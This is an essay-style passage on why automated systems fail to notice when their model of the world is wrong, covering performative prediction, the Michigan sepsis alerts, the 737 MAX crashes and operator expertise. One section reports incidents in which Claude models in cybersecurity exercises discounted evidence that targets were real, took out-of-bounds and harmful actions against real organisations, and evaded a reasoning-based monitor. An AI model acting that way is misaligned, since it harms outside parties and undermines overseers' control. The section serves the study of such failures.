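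Designers also tend to work from an inaccurate picture of how the job is currently done. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as imagined from work as done, and Naikar and Elix collect field studies that illustrate the difference. In one study, aircraft carriers had a rigid hierarchy on paper, but during complex operations the crews switched to a flat organisation in which junior sailors with the right information made critical decisions without asking their superiors. No document described this organisation, and no plan specified when to switch to it. In a large fire department, the rules forbade teams to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one team can push the fire into the other, but a firefighter described an incident in which attacking from opposite sides was the main tactic.

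A system built from the carrier's official chart would send some urgent messages to the wrong person. Learning from records instead helps only if the records show what people did, and staff who break a rule for good reasons may not write it down. Designers are also slow to hear when a system fits the work poorly. Woods points out that staff are responsible for results, so they work around whatever doesn't suit the job, and their success hides the problem from designers. When a workaround fails, reviewers tend to blame human error.

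For similar reasons, replacing a person with a machine changes the task. Woods uses the term "Substitution Myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's part and leave everything else unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker connect this belief with a habit of treating people as components, which they trace to Newton's mechanics and to the French physician La Mettrie in 1747. Suppose the plant installs remote sensors to replace the worker who walks round reading gauges. The sensors read the gauges more often and more accurately, but the worker also passed the maintenance crew every morning, which may be how the control room heard about the pump. Somebody now also has to calibrate the sensors and decide what to do when two of them disagree. The change may still be worth making, but comparing only the gauge readings would leave out most of its effects.

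### When predictions change the data

If people act on a prediction, they can change the thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a mathematical description of this. Let θ stand for the settings of a model. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D*(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with settings θ. Retraining then means choosing the settings that would have done best on the data the previous model gave rise to:

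θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ), for data *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the settings already in use. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is judged on the data its own use would produce.

A website might predict whether visitors will watch each video and give the likely favourites a better place on the page, which makes its forecasts partly come true. Without predictions, 70 per cent of visitors would watch a comedy and 30 per cent a documentary. For every 10 points a forecast is above 50 per cent, the share who actually watch would rise by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, it would fall by 2. These numbers are invented, but the example has the same structure as one in the paper.

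| Version of the model | Forecast for comedies | Share who then watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

Each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 75 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this under certain general conditions. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model's settings change, β limit how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, and γ be the least curvature of the loss. If two models are each retrained on the data they give rise to, they end up at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable point. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

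The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't have the smallest error. Forecasting 83 per cent for comedies and 17 per cent for documentaries lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, even though only 77 per cent of visitors then watch the comedy. The error falls because the exaggerated forecast makes visitors more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this effect steering and distinguish it from learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because nobody can tell from the data a stable model collects that a better model exists.

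Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which retraining never settles. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. A hospital could produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with certain signs develop sepsis without early treatment, and a model sends an alert when it estimates the risk at 20 per cent or more. The alerts lead to early treatment, and only 10 in 100 then develop sepsis. After engineers retrain the model on those records, it estimates the risk at 10 per cent and sends no alerts. Cases return to 40 in 100, the next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. The model is wrong each time because it was trained on patients who received different care from those it is used on.

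*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a stability result that holds whatever form *D*(θ) takes. The result allows a mixture of models, each used for some of the time. This kind of stability limits average error but does not guarantee anything about care. On the imaginary ward, engineers would reach such a mixture by retraining on all past records instead of only the latest. The estimate would hover around 20 per cent, and the alert would be on about two thirds of the time. Over the whole period 20 per cent of the patients would develop sepsis, so the estimate would be right on average, but whether a patient received early treatment would depend on the week they arrived.

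The same loop affects language models, because some of the text they generate ends up in later training data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) discusses the concern about "model collapse", in which repeated training on generated text leaves models unable to produce some kinds of text.

The original theory assumes that the same model always leads to the same data. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the data also depend on the current state of the population, since some groups learn to respond to a new model sooner than others. They also found conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Neither version covers changes that the model doesn't cause, such as a new disease.

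### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In early 2020, many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic. It gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported that there were too many.

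Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Each row below covers the week beginning on the date shown.

| Days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
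| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

By the fourth week, staff had to deal with 1,363 alerts a day, up from 953. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients stayed away, but this doesn't explain the increase. If that had been the only change, and none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to 14 per cent, but the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day.

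Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the model off because of false alerts, and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. But more than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have pointed to people in danger. As Wong and colleagues note, however, hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even accurate alerts may have prompted care that did not suit a viral disease.

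The nurses noticed the mismatch because they had to answer the alerts, and a committee with the authority to act listened to them. Counting the patients with alerts might have led someone to ask about the change slightly earlier. The share of patients with an alert had stayed at 9 or 10 per cent for two months, and across the 24 hospitals it reached 15 per cent in the third week. The count would not have shown whether the extra alerts were mistaken.

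Nurses were less well placed to notice the model's other weakness, missed cases, because these produce no alert, whereas excess alerts interrupt people's work. Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 30,000 patients with almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to DHInsights, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, rarely found one that staff had not already flagged, and often gave false alarms. The article attributes this to the pandemic, but the hospital treated these patients before the pandemic began. Some of the poor fit therefore already existed, and measuring it required a study that compared scores with outcomes.

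Epic has since revised the model, and by 2022 it was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. Other models have had better results. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths fell after a hospital system introduced a newer model in its emergency departments. The alerts went to nurses, who decided whether to tell a doctor and did so about 55 per cent of the time. Those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics promptly. The study compared periods before and after the launch, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Because nurses filtered the alerts, the result also reflects their judgement as well as the model.

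### Can retraining keep up?

An engineer might accept all this and propose retraining the model every week or every night, which is a good solution for many systems. The video site records within minutes whether a visitor watched, and it may have thousands of visitors an hour. If tastes change on Monday, the model can reflect the change by Tuesday. Premise 2 is true of such a site, but it is only weak evidence that the site needs an experienced operator.

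Hospitals have to wait for labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from. Suppose a hospital admits 20 patients a day with a new disease, and doctors need ten days to settle whether each one had sepsis. After three weeks, the hospital has outcomes for about 220 patients. If 11 per cent had sepsis, that is 24 cases. A model that caught 16 of them would appear to catch 67 per cent of cases, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 45 to 84 per cent. The hospital could not yet tell whether its model was failing, and it would have even less chance of training a better one. If engineers added the 220 patients to 40,000 older records, the new disease would make up about half a per cent of the data.

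Unlabelled data arrive sooner than labelled data, and some methods try to adapt a model to new conditions without new labels. The researchers who tested sepsis models on patients from 2017 to 2019 gave one such method 1,500 unlabelled records from that period and labelled records from 2008 to 2016. The resulting model missed about as many cases as one trained in the ordinary way on the labelled records alone. They tested this method at only one risk threshold, so the result doesn't rule out better methods.

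Retraining also creates problems. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, and studies how to reach stability with few new versions. In a hospital, nurses who have learned which alerts to doubt may have to learn again after each update. Where alerts lead to treatment that changes the outcomes, as on the imaginary ward, retraining can even remove an alert because it was working.

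Hospitals therefore need a way to respond before they can retrain the model. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, provides a checklist that begins with a committee whose members understand both the model and its clinical use, and who monitor it with its developers. Michigan had such a committee, but still took three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient to pause the alerts. Automatic counts might shorten that delay. But with so few outcomes available, the decision to keep using the model or switch it off would still depend on what doctors and nurses could see.

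## Why automation often fails to notice that its model is wrong

During the pandemic, the sepsis model at Michigan kept scoring patients as before, and the nurses had to notice that something was wrong. According to premise 3, this is typical, since an automated system cannot reliably detect when its model has stopped fitting. If it could, an incomplete model would matter much less, because the system could stop or alert someone before doing harm.

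### The right action in the wrong world

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) call automation literal-minded when it can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system acts in ways that would be correct if its model were true. They trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about machines that follow their instructions literally.

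Other faults can look the same from the control room. Each row below gives a different reason the chemical plant's software might open the steam valve too far.

| Problem | Example | How an engineer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Component failure | The thermometer sticks at a low reading | Test the thermometer |
| Software bug | A programmer typed "above" instead of "below" | Compare the program with its specification |
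| Ordinary inaccuracy | The thermometer reads one degree low, within its stated tolerance | Compare it with a better thermometer |
| Literal-minded automation | Every part works, but the rule assumes the old pump | Compare the specification with the plant |

These problems can combine. A stuck thermometer is a component failure, but if the software keeps adding steam for an hour because of it, the software is also failing to detect that its model is wrong.

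*Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a classification by Skraaning and colleagues that distinguishes failures of single components, failures that spread through several systems, and breakdowns between people and automation. Engineers who count only broken parts will miss the last kind. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) points out that aircraft automation can perform "as designed" and still lead to a safety event, and emphasizes what the cockpit displays show the crew about the automation's state.

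### What happens at the edge

A system's *competence envelope* is the range of conditions in which it performs acceptably. *Brittleness* is a sudden collapse of performance at or beyond the edge of that range. Automation can be brittle because it compensates for a growing problem until it reaches the limit of its ability to do so.

Suppose the plant's controller holds a vessel at 150 °C with the steam valve 60 per cent open. Dirt is building up on the heating surface, so the valve has to open by another 4 percentage points every hour. The temperature stays at 150 °C for ten hours, until the valve is fully open, and then starts to fall. A temperature alarm gives no warning during those ten hours, but an alarm set to go off when the valve is 80 per cent open gives five hours' notice.

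In January 1997, ice built up on the wings of a Comair commuter aircraft approaching Detroit. The autopilot kept correcting the resulting roll, then disconnected when the bank became too steep for it. The pilots took over an aircraft that was already rolling out of control, and all 29 people on board died.

Woods calls the opposite of brittleness *graceful extensibility*, a system's ability to extend the range of situations it can handle when events push it towards the limits of that range. In his 2018 theory, every person or machine has a limited capacity to respond and will sometimes run short, so each needs neighbours that can add capacity in time. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, recommends tracking the remaining "capacity for maneuver" and adapting before it runs out. The valve alarm is a simple example of this. Woods also cites a mathematical demonstration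 for flight controls by Farjadian and colleagues (2021).

This approach works when a problem uses up something measurable. It would not have helped with the larger pump, because the software had plenty of steam and was about to use it for the wrong purpose. As this case shows, a system can be well outside its competence envelope while it is still far from its physical limits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

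Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and in both the automation had ample power to carry out the wrong action. The aircraft was an update of an older design, with larger engines mounted further forward. When the *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, the new engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS), software designed to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail.

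The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. As long as that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds, stopped, and could start again five seconds later. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches on the control column, but these moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. Dekker and Woods add that MCAS had about twice the effect of the pilots' own control of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the stabiliser. Before the first crash, Boeing did not mention MCAS by name in the pilots' manuals or training.

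In October 2018, engineers fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. Investigators later found the sensor was badly calibrated, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the crew had repeated trouble keeping the nose up. They cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor, turned the stabiliser by hand and reached Jakarta safely.

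According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the previous crew's written report of the problem was incomplete, and nobody fixed the cause. The following morning, 29 October, the aircraft took off again as Lion Air flight 610. Its wings were meeting the air at a normal angle, but in MCAS's model the angle was dangerously high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than twenty times with the electric switches, then handed over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly and lost control. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, HeraldNet reported in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. All 189 people on board died.

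The crew had plenty of signals, but none identified MCAS. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. The speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. A large wheel beside the pilots' knees turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but another automatic system also turned it in normal flight. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the crash, but the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), learned of it only afterwards.

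Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots of a recovery procedure, which was to cut the power to the stabiliser motor and turn the wheel by hand. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 tried it. One of their sensors was reading about 75 degrees and the other about 15. By the time they cut the power, MCAS had pushed the nose down and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented them from turning the wheel by hand. Cutting the power had stopped MCAS but had also disabled the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser, so they had to restore the power to get that control back. MCAS then started again, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

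In a study for the FAA, *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined both crashes and three other accidents. They observed that time pressure and heavy workload affect how crews respond, but described their insights as somewhat speculative. In the two crashes, the automation caused some of that pressure, because each push on the nose gave the pilots another urgent task while they were still trying to find the cause.

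### Was the problem just a missing sensor check?

Many engineers blame the MAX crashes on a simple design fault. They argue that a system with this much power over an aircraft should never have relied on one sensor, and that standard practice would have prevented both crashes. The repair supports this view. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in 2020 compares readings from the two sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. No similar crash had followed by the time Dekker and Woods published their paper in December 2024.

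Dekker and Woods accept that a better sensor arrangement was available. They object to treating each accident as a separate mistake with its own fix, because similar accidents keep happening with different equipment. They also blame how engineers defined the system's boundary. If "the automation" means only the control software, the automation worked and only a sensor failed. In 2015, a safety reviewer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern, and Boeing did not treat MCAS as safety-critical.

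Other accidents show the limits of redundant sensors. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors and three units to process their data. One unit sent brief false readings, which the flight computers were designed to filter out, but the filter failed when two came 1.2 seconds apart. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles after the aircraft left Bilbao. The computers accepted the two readings that agreed, discarded the correct one and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

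Extra sensors give much less protection when one cause can affect several at once. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on about one flight in 10 billion. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as icing, both will fail on roughly one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often.

The engineers are right about MCAS, and the repair shows that automation can sometimes detect a mismatch. But comparing sensors reveals a problem only when their readings disagree, and at the chemical plant all the readings could have been accurate.

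Dekker and Woods go further and call literal-minded automation a general risk that is out of control. The accidents they cite show that the risk is real, but because they were chosen as illustrations, they can't show how common it is. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which airlines adopted more automation.

### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. Most accident investigations concentrate on what the crew did. According to Woods, they instead followed each event from the automation's side, tracing how mismatches arose between people, machines and the actual situation, and how they were resolved.

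They found that automated systems can counteract a crew's attempts to deal with a worsening situation, or hide the misbehaviour of other automated systems. When one system compensates for another's fault, it can bring the aircraft into an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Connections between systems can also spread a fault that would otherwise have stayed in one place. In some cases they made backup equipment useless, because it depended on the same thing as the equipment it was meant to replace.

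Systems that monitor for failures can fail too. A missed failure can delay the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert can prompt them to do something harmful. Crews sometimes couldn't tell which system was controlling what, because the automation had changed its settings without making this clear. The automation then handed them control late and abruptly, as it did over Detroit. Some problems also occurred during busy phases of flight, when crews had the least time to work out what was happening.

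The crews still played a central part in resolving the problems, usually by changing which automated systems were running and what they controlled. This supports the weak claim that some anomalies need people. But all eighteen cases were incidents or accidents, so they cannot show how often automation corrects a problem before anyone has reason to investigate. The study's title refers to cases where automation helped as well as hindered, but the six main findings Woods lists are all about difficulties.

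Perez Gago, in *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, studied investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 and found that a higher percentage of crews responded appropriately to system failures in newer generations of aircraft. Appropriate responses were especially rare when instruments and navigation, fuel systems or automatic flight systems failed. Weak or delayed cues and unexpected links between systems made some failures hard to understand. The reports leave out uneventful flights, and newer aircraft may differ in other ways, such as how airlines train their crews. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that more automation always leaves crews more confused.

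### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An engineer might respond to premise 3 by building a detector, a program that scores how closely each input resembles the data the system was built on. The detector raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

One simple score is the system's own confidence, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested in 2017. A neural network that chooses between several answers gives each answer *i* a number *z*ᵢ and converts the numbers into probabilities:

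*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the network's largest probability is low. Suppose a network for the chemical plant scores three possible diagnoses 4, 1 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 94 per cent. A more unusual input might double all three scores, and that probability would rise to 99.7 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the method often worked better than chance. But Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network gives one answer a probability near 100 per cent when an input is far enough from the training data in nearly any direction.

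Another kind of score measures how far an input is from the training data. Let *x* be the flow and *y* the temperature, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The distance *d*, known as the Mahalanobis distance, is given by

*d*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose flow and temperature usually rise together, with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is 1.5. If flow is 1.5 above and temperature 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither reading is unusual by itself. A detector that measures this distance could have caught the sensor fault on the Ethiopian aircraft, because an angle-of-attack reading of 75 degrees was inconsistent with the other instruments.

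At the chemical plant, a detector trained only on healthy start-ups would have flagged the fast flow and lagging temperature. It could not have distinguished the pump from a failed heater, but it could have alerted the operator. If its training records had included heater failures, the same pattern would have matched them and the detector would have raised no alarm.

No method can get round this without more information. Let *P* be the distribution of readings under familiar conditions and *Q* the distribution under new ones. For any set *A* of readings that trigger the alarm, *P*(*A*) is the false alarm rate and *Q*(*A*) is the detection rate. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, written TV, is the largest difference between *P*(*A*) and *Q*(*A*) for any possible set *A*. It follows immediately that

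*Q*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*A*) + TV

If TV is 0.3 and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the detector can catch at most 31 per cent of the new cases. If the new conditions produce the same readings as the old ones, TV is zero and the detector does no better than raising alarms at random. The plant's engineers could increase TV by recording something else, such as the model number of the pump, but they would first have to realize that it might matter.

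That inequality assumes someone has chosen the best possible alarm, but a detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone. In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can guarantee a nearly optimal detector for every kind of new data if familiar and new data can overlap. They also found restricted settings in which learning is possible, including some where the two never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. A detector can therefore work well in practice, but its designers need a reason to think that new conditions will differ from the old in a way the detector can measure.

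False alarms limit what such a detector can do. A detector that checks the plant once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 526 false alarms. The system also needs something safe to do after an alarm. The repaired MCAS can switch itself off because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but a driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway has no option as simple as that.

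A system that states probabilities can express doubt without a separate detector if it is *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. A system that is well calibrated on familiar questions may not be in new conditions. Training can also weaken calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before it was trained as an assistant, and less so afterwards.

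### When AI models discounted the evidence

Language models can read evidence about their surroundings and reason about it in words, so in principle they can notice a mismatch that no designer listed. Set-up mistakes in some cybersecurity exercises in 2026 accidentally tested this ability. The instructions told several Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was real, and the models acted on real organisations' systems.

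*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July by Claude's developer, Anthropic, treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models appeared to mistake real targets for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and corrected the first account. Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and now found that the models had discounted considerable evidence that the setting was real.

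To test this, Anthropic took the outputs that a model called Claude Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1 per cent as such. It had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. An internal research model spent much longer testing whether its surroundings were real, but it also reached the wrong conclusion. During that testing, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, compared with 66 per cent when a separate copy saw each piece alone.

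The 79 per cent figure would mean less if the copies also tended to mistake genuine simulations for the real world. But the copies and the original were the same model, so the difference between 79 and 1 per cent must come from what else was in the model's context or from how Anthropic asked the question. Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the record. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged possible effects on the real world. That share later fell almost to zero, then rose to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the record of earlier steps, which suggests that the accumulated record was part of the problem.

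The model's stated probabilities were no better. Its target was real, but at one point it put the chance of that at 5 per cent. When a researcher asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent.

Even when the model wrote that its target might be real, it often carried on. Anthropic replayed one decision many times with stronger clues that the setting was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote this rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took the out-of-bounds action stayed near 45 per cent. When a single unambiguous statement said that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

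Reminders also wore off quickly. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three steps earlier.

This goes beyond literal-mindedness in the original sense. Unlike MCAS, which had no way to detect its mistake, Mythos 5 could recognise the relevant evidence but mostly didn't act on it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly wrote that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic could not determine how sincere Mythos 5's statements about a simulation were, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence of unstated doubts. The evidence is also limited because replays can differ from the original events and other AI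 models did much of the scoring.

One simple remedy is to give the model a permitted way to abandon a task it can no longer complete. When the instructions included one, the internal research model used it within four steps in every replay that began when its original target became unavailable. Newer models have also improved. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

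A second system can watch the first, but it needs independent access to the evidence. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably when Anthropic tested them on the incidents. The separate copies of Mythos 5 also judged the evidence better without the earlier reasoning, so a monitor may do better if it sees the raw outputs before the model's explanation of them.

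## What experienced operators know that the automation does not

An operator can correct a system's error about its surroundings only with knowledge the system lacks or doesn't use. According to premise 4, experienced operators have information and knowledge that the designer's model lacks. "Experience" is too vague to test, since an operator with twenty years at a plant may have spent them on quiet night shifts. The table divides it into kinds of knowledge that an engineer could check one at a time.

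| Kind of knowledge | Example at the chemical plant | Could the software have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Observations no sensor records | The heater pipe is hot to the touch | Yes, if somebody thinks to fit a sensor |
| Causal understanding | A larger pump brings in cold liquid faster than the heater can warm it | Partly, with a good physical model |
| History of this plant | A crew changed the pump last week | Yes, if it can read the maintenance records |
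| Which goals may be traded | A late start-up costs less than an overheated vessel | Only for trade-offs it has been given or has learned |
| People to ask | The fitter who installed the pump | Yes, if it can contact the fitter and knows what to ask |

Engineers could give the software the missing fact and see whether it then handles the start-up correctly. If it does, the operator's advantage was access to that fact, and a cable or a database link could remove it. If it doesn't, the advantage lies in how the operator uses facts, which is harder to copy. Maintenance records would help only if the software could also work out how a larger pump affects the temperature.

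### Recognising a situation and finishing the design

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they seldom compared options. They usually recognised a fire as a familiar type, so they knew what to watch for, what to expect next, what they could hope to achieve and what normally worked. They then imagined doing the usual thing in this building. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or tried another, and otherwise they went ahead. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is fast because the commander needs only one workable plan rather than the best of several.

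Experience also helps people notice when they have misread a situation. In one of Klein's cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire, but the fire didn't respond, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out before he could explain why, and the floor then collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. He had no reading that identified a basement fire, but he knew how a kitchen fire should behave and noticed that this one was behaving differently.

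Recognition can also mislead operators. At Three Mile Island, they thought they recognised a system that was filling up with water, so they cut the flow that would have saved the core. Operators can trust the patterns they have learned only where the work is regular enough to learn from and they find out promptly when they are wrong.

When no pattern fits, operators have to reason from how the plant works. The operator, whom Rasmussen and Goodstein call the "representative on site", then completes the design by choosing a response the designer couldn't specify. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), describes operators filling gaps that designers left, and adds that this increases their workload and makes unpredicted outcomes more likely. American regulators also allow for such gaps by letting the pilot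 in command break the normal flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, without specifying what to do instead.

Operators do much of this finishing work on ordinary days. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports that found only 12.4 per cent kept fully to the heights and path of the published arrival route. They caution that the figure doesn't show why the rest deviated. Some pilots were probably avoiding storms, and air traffic controllers ask for many of the changes.

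### Technicians and nuclear crews

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The technicians' role was to gather data for the program, an arrangement Woods had criticised two years earlier. The work repeatedly departed from the program's script. Technicians met faults the program was not designed to handle, special conditions and instructions too vague to follow literally, and they had to recover from errors. This took knowledge and initiative that their assigned role did not include. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because current AI systems can handle a vague instruction or an unexpected fact much better than programs of that period could.

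*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested a different kind of designer's model, the detailed written procedures that nuclear operators follow in an emergency. Some people thought that operators only needed to follow these procedures. The researchers designed emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover and ran them on training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five people, took part in two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse.

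In one emergency, the valves between the reactor's high-pressure cooling water and a connected low-pressure system began to leak. Water escaped through a relief valve into a tank, which burst and set off radiation alarms in the reactor's containment building. Later a pipe broke in a neighbouring building. The alarms led crews to the procedure for a leak inside containment, where one step was to "identify and isolate the leakage", with no explanation of how.

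Five of the 11 crews noticed an early alarm from the low-pressure system, though the procedures did not direct them to investigate it. All five checked that system's other readings, and four of them soon identified the problem. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the neighbouring building, phoned with information. Of the two that received no call, one traced the water back from the burst tank and found the missed alarm on a printout, and the other never located the fault. In a real plant the delay could have been serious, because crews could no longer isolate this leak once the pipe had broken.

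By the end, eight of the 11 crews had a single plausible explanation for all the symptoms. Two believed there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem. Eight of 11 is 73 per cent, but with so few crews the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 94 per cent. In each of the study's scenarios, at least one crew struggled to identify the source of the problem and deal with it.

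The other emergency combined a loss of water to the steam generators with a leaking relief valve whose indicator read "closed", much like the one at Three Mile Island. At one plant, crews restored the water and then had to return to an earlier procedure that included steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem and knowingly left operators to finish that part of the design, telling them in a background document to use judgement.

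Crews did worse when they had to trade one goal against another. At the other plant, they could turn on a safety system that would make up for the leak but might delay the return of water to the steam generators. Most didn't realise the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. The majority let conditions get worse until the procedure gave them a clear instruction. This is evidence against assuming operators know which goals they may sacrifice, at least when their training has emphasised following procedures.

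Roth and colleagues also describe an earlier, smaller comparison between crews of training instructors and an AI program that simulated an operator's reasoning. The program and the crews used similar evidence and knowledge to identify a leak, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. Some of what operators knew about causes could be written into software, even with the technology of the early 1990s.

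The 1994 study supports premise 4 in a limited form. Operators had useful knowledge that was not in the procedures. But the researchers chose the emergencies because the procedures fell short, so the results can't show how often that happens in practice.

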